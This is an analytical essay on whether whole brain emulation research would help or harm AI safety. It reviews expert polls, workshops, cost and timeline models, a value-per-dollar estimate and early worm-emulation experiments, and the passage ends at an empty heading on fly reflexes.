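An invented example shows how timing could determine whether emulation research helps or harms. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 14% if AI built from scratch comes first and 20% if emulation does, and that a big research programme makes emulation ten percentage points more likely to come first, all at the expense of AI built from scratch. The programme then improves humanity's overall chances by a tenth of six points, or 0.6 of a percentage point. If it also makes superhuman AI arrive a few years earlier, and the lost preparation time reduces those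 chances by more than 0.6 of a point, the programme does more harm than good. Most of the participants could still have agreed with the 2009 majority about which technology they would like to see first.

Salamon and Muehlhauser conceded that their elicitation had many design shortcomings and called the result a current best guess. A reader of the report noticed that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist. This is a serious gap because the group also judged that brain-like AI would probably arrive before emulation, and that judgment depends partly on what neuroscience is likely to discover and in what order. Another reader asked whether a "win" included partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and nothing else, and the 14% is hard to interpret without an answer.

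The same reader pointed out that the timing argument applies equally to AI built from scratch. Muehlhauser agreed, and said the institute had already recommended against speeding up that work too. He also agreed that the conclusion allowed for accelerating particular topics within emulation research. The reader guessed that emulation offered more such topics than AI built from scratch. The reader had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help careless AI developers as much as careful ones.

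Others who discussed the report doubted that emulation would change the odds much. One argued that emulated researchers would speed up careless AI projects as well as careful ones, so the careful projects would gain only if they obtained more emulations than everyone else. The reply was that the race would at least be fairer. Safety researchers need a large advantage before emulation because their problem is harder, but a group that controlled the first emulations might need only a small lead and would have little reason to rush into building AGI. This is Salamon's argument about lead time again, and it has the same weakness, since it depends on a careful group developing emulation first.

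### A milder verdict from Oxford

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, said in an online discussion that his colleagues had no uniform position at the time. His private estimate was that their opinions added up to a weak consensus in favour of emulation. He thought a working emulation would make safe AI tremendously easier to build, since developers could, for example, instruct an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would advise after a thousand subjective years of thought.

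The person who had asked Armstrong compared this with the weak consensus against emulation at the Singularity Institute and concluded that there was no strong case for pushing either way. In May 2014, the same person spoke to the Oxford institute's project manager, who described a widespread consensus there for slowing progress on all artificial intelligence and said that emulations might be less safe than AI designed on mathematical principles. Opinion in Oxford may have shifted. But these are two people's impressions of what their colleagues thought, and they may differ only because the two had been talking to different colleagues.

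Armstrong also observed that, among the people he knew, those who knew the most neurobiology thought it would be hardest to turn a partial emulation into brain-like AI, and those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. This bears on the 2011 workshop because, if the biologists are right, a workshop without neuroscientists would tend to overrate the danger of spillover. But the biologists, who know how complicated neurons are, may underestimate how much of that complexity an AI developer can discard.

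### Surveys of which route would succeed

Two larger surveys from the same period included emulation among the possible routes to human-level AI. They help in judging whether people took emulation seriously, but their questions about it did not concern safety.

The first poll took place at a four-day conference that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain, and had respondents circle the most likely of three options. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose emulation, 12 chose a system substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one.

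Sandberg and Bostrom note that these numbers are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Even if the 32 had been a random sample of a larger group of experts, the share of that group choosing emulation could have been anywhere from about 13% to 42%. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that the respondents selected themselves and included parties of visitors who probably shared opinions, and they advise taking the results with "a large grain of salt". AI built from scratch has advanced so far since then that a similar group would probably answer quite differently today.

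Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Eight of the 24 answers they list mention emulation or uploading, mostly of animals such as a simple mammal, a dog or a monkey. One respondent specified a monkey emulation "without legal regulation in place". Another, who didn't mention emulation, named the point at which researchers agree that they understand the core algorithms of the human brain.

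The cautious plan is to work up to humans through animals. If these respondents are right, human-level machines, whether emulations or something else, would arrive within five years of a successful monkey emulation. That would leave little time to establish that a copied mind keeps its values.

Many respondents gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from human-level machines. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for the probability that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. This is the only correct forecast from any of the polls, but a single forecast is little evidence of the group's judgement.

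Vincent Müller and Bostrom later surveyed several groups of experts, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI and attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let people choose several from a list. The groups gave very similar answers except about emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the conference participants and none of the most-cited authors.

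Either group could be the biased one. People who travel to a conference on AGI are more likely than most to have heard the case for emulation, and to like it. The most-cited authors had built their careers on other approaches, and many may never have read about brain scanning. The gap between the groups shows that an organiser could have got nearly any level of support for emulation by choosing whom to invite. The results also don't show how many people thought emulation would come first, since someone who ticked four approaches counted as a supporter of each.

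In the Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and the remaining respondents over which kind of AI would come first. With 35 people in four groups, they could have detected only a very large difference. People who attend the same conference may also think more like one another than like others in their professions.

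### Carboncopies, March 2019

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, held an online workshop on AI safety on 16 March 2019. Its founder, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, interviewed three guests, and members of the foundation's board joined panel discussions with the audience. Wiley (2019) summarised the event in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. He was a board member and a panellist, but he reports plenty of scepticism.

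Koene asked whether emulation would let humanity keep up with AI or make matters worse, for example if one bad person became an all-powerful upload. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of several organisations working on AI risk, doubted that emulation could help people keep up. He said nobody could have done much to keep horses competitive with cars.

Tallinn also worried about highly capable emulations that weren't quite human. If giving up part of their humanity brought emulations some other advantage, those that did so might pull ahead of the rest and start a runaway process without any AGI. Shulman had described similar pressures on groups of copies, but Tallinn's scenario requires only a single lineage willing to make that trade.

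Anders Sandberg thought it would be better to meet the dangers of AI early, while systems were still manageable. His worst case was AI that works well until it becomes dangerous and nobody can stop it. He and Koene also discussed spillover and concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily advance AI much. Both men had spent years working towards emulation, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Wiley supports the conclusion with the roadmap's argument that a team can copy a brain without understanding it.

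Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who chaired the AGI conference series, was the least impressed with emulation. He thought it was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. He was more worried about the AI of the time and the AGI that might develop from it. He said companies and governments were using AI mainly for selling, spying and killing.

Participants did not vote, and their recommendations were broad. Tallinn called for more coordination between researchers. Goertzel wanted democratic control of AI and a shift in research money from marketing and weapons to medicine, education and the arts. Wiley disagreed about democratic control because he feared that majorities would use AI against minorities. Although the workshop's host organisation exists to bring about whole brain emulation, none of these recommendations was for or against speeding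 it up.

### Foresight's workshops in 2023 and 2024

Thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire in May 2023, after language models had made short AI timelines much more believable. The organisers therefore wanted to know whether emulation could be sped up enough to matter. The speakers included neuroscientists, microscopists, AI safety researchers, Robin Hanson and davidad, who presented his uploading plan.

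Participants disagreed widely about how hard whole brain emulation would be. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. Renaud Jolivet, a cellular neuroscientist, complained that the earlier speakers had overlooked glia, for which no adequate computational models existed. A working group that wanted to include these cells expected a complete model to take fifty years.

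Lisa Thiergart had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation had some potential to help with alignment, but warned that regulation and moral objections could slow it, and that teams would need to keep some technical findings confidential. Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety spoke about the welfare of AI systems. He regarded emulations as an easy case for moral concern because they would be so much like people.

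Foresight Institute mostly lists familiar safety considerations: better oversight and feedback for AI systems as a benefit, and spillover as a risk. The workshop included an informal survey on when AGI would arrive and what might go wrong, but Foresight published no figures. Opinions varied widely, though participants tended to consider short timelines plausible. Their fears included misuse, human extinction and AI-run totalitarian states.

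Participants voted on which of their own project proposals was most promising. The winner, a comparison of methods for imaging brain tissue, received $3,000. A plan to find and upload the simplest possible set of neurons received $2,000, and a plan to map how brain–computer interfaces might help alignment received $1,000. Nobody had proposed a project to study whether emulation was safe, so we can infer very little from the vote about whether participants thought it was.

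The participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed an update and planned to publish one at the following year's workshop. When that workshop met in Berkeley in May 2024, a group was still working out what the update should contain and thought it needed a few more months.

*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes the Berkeley meeting. About sixty people listened to talks, voted on approaches, split into groups to work on them, and then compared the approaches.

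| Approach | Hoped-for benefit | Main risks the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation, built from detailed scans | A good enough copy of a human shares human values | May come too late; partial results might influence AGI development |
| Low-fidelity emulation, trained on recordings and behaviour | Human-like AI, possibly soon enough to matter | Too little data; unreliable in new situations; open to abuse |
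| Smarter humans, through gene editing or brain–computer interfaces | Better alignment researchers | Faster unsafe AI; changed values; damaged mental health |
| AI with social instincts modelled on the brain | AI that understands and likes people | It might read feelings without caring about them |
| Brain-like AI | Easier to interpret and control | The same research could speed up unaligned AGI |

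The first benefit is almost true by definition, since a copy faithful enough to keep a person's values will have those values. The difficulty is knowing how faithful the copy must be and whether anyone can make one. The group working on high-fidelity emulation considered its approach safer than the low-fidelity one but thought that combining the two might help. Combining them would presumably bring back some of the trained parts that weaken the safety case.

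A few speakers raised difficulties. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford thought that successful emulations should begin with human values, but that selection could change those values over time, depending on the environment people create for the emulations. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, said that uploading or brain–computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, but warned that even a direct connection to AI might leave them at risk. Sandberg advised the field to treat its critics' objections as free feedback.

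The organisers also surveyed participants on what was holding emulation research back. The choices included lack of funding, lack of neuroscience expertise and lack of interest among AI safety researchers. They did not include the possible danger of the research, so anyone who thought this was the main obstacle had to choose "other". A survey like that can help a funder that has already decided to support emulation choose what to pay for, but it can't help much in deciding whether to support it.

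The workshop's time estimates were also rough. The comparison of approaches lists seven years for a low-fidelity human emulation, while the group that worked on the idea allowed up to twenty years for a comprehensive human model. Rao says participants didn't all agree on the timelines and that the estimates are only ballpark figures.

### Many of the same people

Some of the same people took part in several of these meetings, so the meetings are not fully separate pieces of evidence. At least 16 of the 29 participants Foresight names for 2023 are also on its 2024 list. Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and the Oxford survey, spoke at the Carboncopies workshop and co-chaired both Foresight workshops. Koene hosted the Carboncopies workshop and gave talks at both Foresight workshops. Salamon is the source for the 2009 poll and co-wrote the report on the 2011 workshop.

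The two institutes that leaned in different directions weren't independent either. Muehlhauser wrote that their researchers had talked for thousands of hours, and that Shulman had just spent two weeks in Oxford working on strategy with the staff there almost every day. People who talk that much usually converge, so their continued disagreement is some evidence that the question is difficult.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much shared opinion reduces the value of a large group. If *n* people each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as the average of

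*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. Nobody knows *r* for these workshops. If it were 0.3, thirty participants would be worth about three independent ones, and sixty would be worth only slightly more. Inviting more people from the same circle therefore adds very little, while one well-informed outsider might add a lot.

Funding and enthusiasm both tilt workshop attendance towards supporters of emulation research. In 2024, Foresight was planning a $20 million programme of grants and prizes for emulation, and some of the speakers already had Foresight grants. People who think a technology matters tend to work on it and raise money for it, so there's nothing sinister about this. But those who think emulation research is pointless or harmful have less reason to spend two days at a workshop about how to advance it.

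The polls are better evidence about which considerations people find decisive. The 2011 group declined to promote emulation despite its strong fear of AI, and timing decided the matter. A future poll could also ask participants for each probability in Bostrom's argument about two transitions, and how much a given sum of money would affect which technology comes first. Organisers could put these questions to neuroscientists, AI developers and safety researchers separately, and collect the answers before anyone gives a talk.

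## Estimates of timing, cost and value

People who build a numerical model of an emulation project have to write down what each part of the project needs, whereas poll respondents can give a date without explaining it. Readers of the model can substitute their own guesses and see what changes. Only a few people have built such models, and all of them had to guess the most important inputs, but the models are still useful for seeing which guesses matter.

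### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, asked when three things would all be available: enough computing power at a price some project could pay, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running program. Emulation has to wait for the slowest of them, so

arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

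A Monte Carlo model deals with uncertain inputs by drawing each one at random, working out the answer, and repeating this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios from these inputs:

- The level of detail needed is usually close to the roadmap's level for ion channels and voltages, in line with opinion at the 2007 workshop. This sets how much computing power an emulation requires.
- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
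- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve, which Sandberg fitted to historical data and which eventually flattens.
- Serious work on whole-brain scanning begins at some point in the thirty years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but with a spread of thirty years, because Sandberg thought nobody could say how long it would take.

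Suppose that serious research starts in 2030, scanning works by 2041, affordable hardware arrives in 2045, and the neuroscience takes until 2062. Emulation then arrives in 2062, and cheaper computers would not have made it arrive sooner.

Half of the scenarios that reached emulation did so before 2064. The probability of emulation before 2040 was only 2.4%. Sandberg also tried different historical data and a different curve.

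| Assumption about computing power | Median date | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

Although exponential growth never stops, the exponential curve gives the latest date because it follows the slow average growth rate of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000.

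The medians also leave out every scenario in which computers never become good enough, which was 20% of the main scenarios and 51% of those using the older data. The version using the older data has the earliest median, but it gives slightly less than an even chance that emulation ever arrives. Sandberg warned against taking the failure rates seriously, but 2064 is still the median only for scenarios in which emulation happens.

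Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware comes last, people get plenty of warning, because emulated animals appear while human emulations are still too expensive to run. When neuroscience comes last, human emulations could arrive suddenly, as Hanson feared, after decades of apparent failure.

Sandberg described the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, and advised taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model also includes no budget for scanning, and later estimates put the cost of scanning a human brain well above the billion dollars he allowed for computing.

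### Costs and dates from the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues say that for about a decade after Sandberg's paper, most estimates were kept in private spreadsheets or shared in informal conversations. They released their report as a preprint in October 2025 and published the final version and its data in January 2026.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammals are much harder. A person needs about 40 hours to correct a computer's tracing of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex, and at that rate correcting a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. In the best-known cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, people have fully corrected only about 2% of the neurons.

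Schons, who led the project, gave dates for the first emulations in the accompanying essay.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of the first emulation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | About $100 million | Within three to eight years |
| Mouse | 70 million | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | Tens of billions | Late 2040s |

He called the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they assume that somebody has already succeeded with a smaller brain. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human twenty to fifty, which could delay a human emulation until as late as the end of the century. In May 2026, the Allen Institute repeated the estimate of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, but one of the report's authors works there, so this isn't independent support. The report's short summary,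 *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives similar costs for each size of brain, with a human project starting at $10 billion.

The human figure depends on prices continuing to fall. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars at current prices. To map a brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Correcting the reconstruction of a single rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a new AI system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly speeds up this work 84-fold on good images. If it achieved the same speedup on all images, correction would cost about $12 per neuron, which is close to the mouse target but more than a thousand times the human one.

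Even a human emulation in the late 2040s might be of little use for AI safety. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, so they would model a generic human brain. The safety argument requires copying a particular person's memories and character, which would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

### AGI forecasts now fall much earlier

In late 2026, forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November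 2026). Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published.

These forecasters use different definitions, but the differences don't affect the comparison with emulation. Schons's optimistic date is about twenty years after Sentinel's, and Sandberg's median is about thirty-six years after Sentinel's. Even Erdil's date is several years before the projected date for a generic human emulation. Bostrom thought that promoting emulation made most sense if AI and emulation would otherwise arrive at about the same time, which very few people who follow AI closely now expect.

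The emulation dates assume that research continues at roughly its normal pace, and AGI might change that. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole project. Technicians still have to handle tissue, chemicals take time to work, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. If half of a 22-year programme were analysis that AI could do instantly and half were laboratory work that it couldn't speed up, the programme would still take eleven years.

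Whether eleven years is about right depends on how much of the laboratory work can run in parallel.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

The fullest attempt to answer this is the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* lists the memo's author as djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong. The author worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, and says that the ideas are the author's own and that the main text was extensively edited by a human. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished and contain most of the arithmetic, so they are worth checking.

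The memo starts with scanning. Twenty electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would need about 190,000, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. (The author writes as though somebody had already done the mouse scan, but the figures look like a 2023 projection that Schons also reports.)

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. At that rate, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, though not sharply enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the better tissue preparation, the scan would take around 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps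 $4 billion. Nobody has yet done this, and it may not work.

Scanning the brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers, who would process the brain in more than a million small blocks. Scanning it in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, but manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable ones a year. The chemistry would take several weeks however many microscopes were used.

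People could not trace all the neurons by hand. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on one sample of human cortex, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, so AI would presumably do nearly all the work. One appendix estimates that this would take 30 to 300 chip-years of computing. The upper figure seems to be a mistake. The two methods the appendix compares differ a hundredfold, so it should be about 3,000. Even 3,000 chip-years would cost only about $53 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the mistake hardly affects the total cost.

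The harder problem is learning how neurons change over hours and days. The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and measuring what has changed. Each measurement destroys the sample and costs $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to 10 billion. No one knows how many measurements would be needed, because no one has tried to learn the full rules governing these changes for even one type of neuron. Each batch also needs one to three months to mature, regardless of the experimenter's skill.

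Assuming superintelligent AI and roughly $10 billion for equipment, the author estimates three to twelve months for these experiments, two to four months for testing the method on mice, and two to four months for the human scan. The steps must happen mostly in sequence, so the total is seven to twenty months. The author thinks more than a year is realistic, and longer if the project also tests the method on monkeys.

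This is far shorter than Schons's two decades because it assumes unlimited expertise and far more money. It may be too optimistic, since the mouse tests have to show whether a copy learns and behaves normally over long periods, and a few months is little time to find that out. Even on this estimate, AGI would exist for most of a year before the first emulation is running, and AI developers would keep working during that time.

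### Chips, dollars and speed

The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the requirement as radically uncertain. The memo uses the more detailed of the two models they analysed. This model divides each neuron into five compartments, lets synapses weaken with use and recover over short periods, and updates everything 10,000 times a second.

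With 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. The memo converts this in several steps into a number of H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use.

| How the program runs | H100s for one emulation | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates every synapse at every step, counting only arithmetic | About 209,000 | Arithmetic |
| The same, allowing for the time spent moving data | 400,000 to 1,000,000 | Memory speed |
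| Updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, uses less precise numbers, and includes long-term plasticity | About 40,000 | Memory size |
| Also leaves out the weakest synapses | 10,000 to 20,000 | Memory size |

Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all the updates in the first version change nothing, and skipping them gives the biggest saving. After that, the chips mainly store the synapses.

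The author's central estimate is 20,000 chips per emulation, which at $2 per chip per hour comes to $40,000 an hour. This figure assumes that weak synapses can be left out, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Including them raises the cost to about $80,000 an hour. A company might accept leaving them out, but someone who wants a faithful copy of a trustworthy person should probably budget for all of the synapses.

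Renting 20,000 chips for a year would cost about $350 million, which is within the range Sandberg assumed for the hypothetical projects in his model. If this level of detail is sufficient, the necessary hardware, which most often arrived last in his model, is already available. If more detail is needed, the cost could rise enormously. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a more realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments, and neither of their models includes glia or the brain's slower chemical signals.

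Speed is limited in a different way, because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. To run at *N* times real time, the computer must complete each step in 100/*N* microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds per step for the neurons' arithmetic alone. At five times real time, a step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for messages between chips, but at ten times it can take only 10, which is too short even for the arithmetic.

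A project could buy more chips so that each handled fewer neurons, and might reach ten times real time at about double the price. At a hundred times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back, so buying more of today's chips would not overcome that limit.

Nobody has come close to these speeds. The largest simulation so far, which a Chinese team ran in 2024 on 14,000 chips, had much simpler neurons and ran at 1/120 of real time. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity, which must have taken around ten hours at that speed.

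At one to five times real time, an hour of the emulated person's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000. The memo compares this with $200 an hour for a senior professional. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 41 people have answered a similar question, *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, and their current estimate is $5,306 per subjective hour. Their range is about $90 to $236,000, so it doesn't mean much that their estimate is close to the memo's. Some forecasters may also have assumed much cheaper chips than today's.

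Developers might cut the price by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that the brain's useful work might need only about 10^15 operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's model would need even after its savings. The memo's author thinks a smaller network could probably learn how someone behaves over a few seconds, but learning how a person's beliefs develop over years might require running the full emulation for years to provide examples. The result would also be another trained imitation of a person, with the same doubts about how it would act in unfamiliar situations.

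### The four-year lead again

If emulations run at five times real time, Salamon's four-year lead gives 20 subjective years instead of 4,000, and Bostrom's six-month lead gives 2.5 instead of 50,000. If the leading project also has to spend the first year of Salamon's four-year lead building the emulations, the 20 subjective years fall to 15.

Twenty years is still a lot of thinking time, and many scientific fields have changed completely in less. But emulations would be far more expensive than ordinary researchers. One emulation would cost about $1.4 billion to run for four years. A team of a hundred would cost $140 billion and occupy two million chips, about 5% of the AI chips that the memo expects to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. The same money would employ nearly 90,000 people at $200 an hour for those four years.

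Those people couldn't do twenty years of work in sequence, so the emulations would still be worth having for problems where each idea depends on the previous one, but they would be a poor way to buy a large amount of research. Salamon was assuming future computers. If emulation follows AGI by only a year or so, though, it will have to run on chips similar to today's.

### What $100 million would buy

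The memo ends by estimating how much a donor would improve safety by spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI. The author thinks emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to matter in an unrestricted race. All of the estimated value therefore comes from a world in which governments halt further AI development, giving emulation time to catch up.

The author guesses that $100 million would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. The gain is small because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier work and because other people are funding the field too. If AGI were ten years away, for example, the author assumes that all research done before then would bring emulation forward by two months, and that the donor would have paid for about 15% of that research. By contrast, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* argues that because the field is small,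 any funder "can have outsized impact". Both could be right. A small field gives each donor a large share of the progress, but it can't quickly absorb a billion dollars, because laboratories take years to hire and train people.

Nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Suppose it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that it survives for *t* months is then exp(−*ht*). Let *T* be the number of months needed to build an emulation with the donor's help, and *d* the time the donor saves, so that without the donation it would take *T* + *d*. The donation makes the difference if the moratorium lasts until *T* but breaks down in the next *d* months. The probability of that is

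gain = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − exp(−*hd*))

When *d* is small, this is roughly *hd* × exp(−*hT*). A very fragile moratorium gives a small gain because it collapses before anybody finishes an emulation. A very stable one also gives a small gain because the emulation would have arrived in time anyway. The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals about

*d* / (*eT*) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

with *T* set to 12 months. The author lowers this to 0.3%, since the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly the most convenient length. That seems fair. The formula gives at least 0.3% for any moratorium with an expected length between about four months and seven years, so the answer isn't very sensitive to *h*.

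The remaining steps are simpler:

1. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all.
2. If so, there is a 10% chance that the political situation allows a moratorium. Together these make 1%.
3. In that world, getting emulations before the moratorium collapses reduces existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10, or three in a million, which is 0.03 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). That is the return on $100 million, so the rate is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

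The memo gives a better rate, 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, for the first $10 million, and only 0.05 for a $1 billion programme, because each additional dollar saves less time. The author thinks the $10 million grant might be worth making and the $1 billion programme clearly isn't, but doesn't say what rate would make a grant worthwhile.

### How far the answer moves

The two 10% guesses are the easiest to dispute. The table shows the result, in basis points per billion dollars, for different values of these guesses with everything else held fixed.

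| Chance that emulations are useful | 1% chance of a moratorium | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The highest figure in the table is 2,500 times the lowest, and reasonable people hold views across that whole range. Someone who agrees with MIRI that alignment should wait for enhanced humans would put the chance that emulation would be useful well above 10%, while someone who is sure that copies would have badly distorted minds, which the memo's author considers quite possible, might put it below 1%.

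The twelve-month figure depends on AI already being able to do most of the science when the moratorium begins. If governments stopped AI development earlier, emulation researchers would be back on something like Schons's timetable. The maximum gain depends only on the ratio *d*/*T*. If $100 million saved one year out of twenty, the maximum would be about 1.8%, twice the memo's. A fly-scale project costs about that much, and Schons considers success with a small brain a necessary first step, so saving a year isn't absurd. But the moratorium would have to last for decades, which would be very hard to achieve by treaty.

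A more basic limitation is that none of the factors can be negative, so the estimated benefit can be tiny but the calculation can't show that the research does harm. The memo separately estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about a day. A supporter and an opponent of emulation research could therefore accept every number in the main calculation and still disagree about whether to fund it.

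The inputs also differ widely in quality.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons; cortical neurons firing a few times a second | Measurement |
| Memory and rental price of an H100 | Product specification and market price |
| Time to image a small block of expanded tissue | Measurement on a tiny sample |
| 170 trillion synapses | Estimate; others use 100 trillion |
| Sharp images at 56 times the speed | Assumption that two existing methods can be combined |
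| Five compartments per neuron | Choice of model |
| Leaving out weak synapses safely | Untested assumption |
| Number of experiments needed to learn how neurons change | Unknown |
| Months that a donor would save | Guess |
| Usefulness of emulations, chance of a moratorium, reduction in risk | Guesses |

Most of the measurements are in the estimates of scanning and computing, so the conclusion that early emulations would be slow and expensive is fairly solid for this type of model. The estimate of value is almost entirely guesswork. Even the world's annual spending on basic neuroscience, which somebody could look up, is in doubt. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts it at roughly $0.5 billion. The memo's author repeats the figure but adds that it had no citation and that Claude thought $2 to 4 billion was more likely.

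## Laboratory experiments on brains and brain-trained AI

Estimates of the resources emulation would require depend partly on unmeasured biology, some of which laboratories can measure. Neuroscientists have built models of worms, flies, rats and mice and compared them with living animals, which tests how much of an animal a model can reproduce. Other researchers have trained image-recognition programs on brain recordings to see whether the programs become harder to fool. These training experiments come closest to directly testing whether using information from brains makes an AI safer.

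### Worms that crawl but don't learn

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easy case to emulate, since biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) set out to explain how the worm's physiology produces its behaviour. They built their simulation from interchangeable modules, including neurons and a soft body, so that people could improve one part without rebuilding the rest.

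Kim and Shlizerman (2018), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected a model of the nervous system to model muscles and a body, and let forces on the body affect the neurons. They tested it by injecting current into chosen neurons and by pushing on the body. The simulated worm crawled forwards or backwards, or turned, only when they stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons (neurons that pass signals between other neurons). Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in a later abstract also called *Dynamic Worm*, describe a version with 279 neurons that covers all of the worm's nervous system outside the throat.

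The wiring can produce wormlike movement if someone stimulates the right neurons. It is harder to tell whether the model would crawl away when a living worm would, because the experimenters chose the stimulation.

The most advanced whole-worm simulation as of 2026 is BAAIWorm, which reproduces basic movement. Its synapses keep fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. *From small brains to smart machines* describes a similar model that combines the connectome, recorded physiology, muscle mechanics and a simulated habitat, and suggests that it could replace some slow experiments on live worms. That is a reasonable use for a model that gets movement right, but such a model still falls well short of Sandberg and Bostrom's test, in which the emulation of a trained animal keeps the trained response.

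Part of the trouble is that the wiring diagram omits some signalling. Worm neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses, and Mineault and colleagues note that activity therefore spreads differently from what the connections alone predict. They don't know how serious this problem will be in larger animals. The strengths of connections can also matter more than which connections exist. One group has proposed measuring these effects directly by stimulating every neuron in the worm in turn and recording how the others respond. The worm suits this experiment because researchers can record most of its neurons while it is alive.

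### Fly wiring predicts fly reflexes

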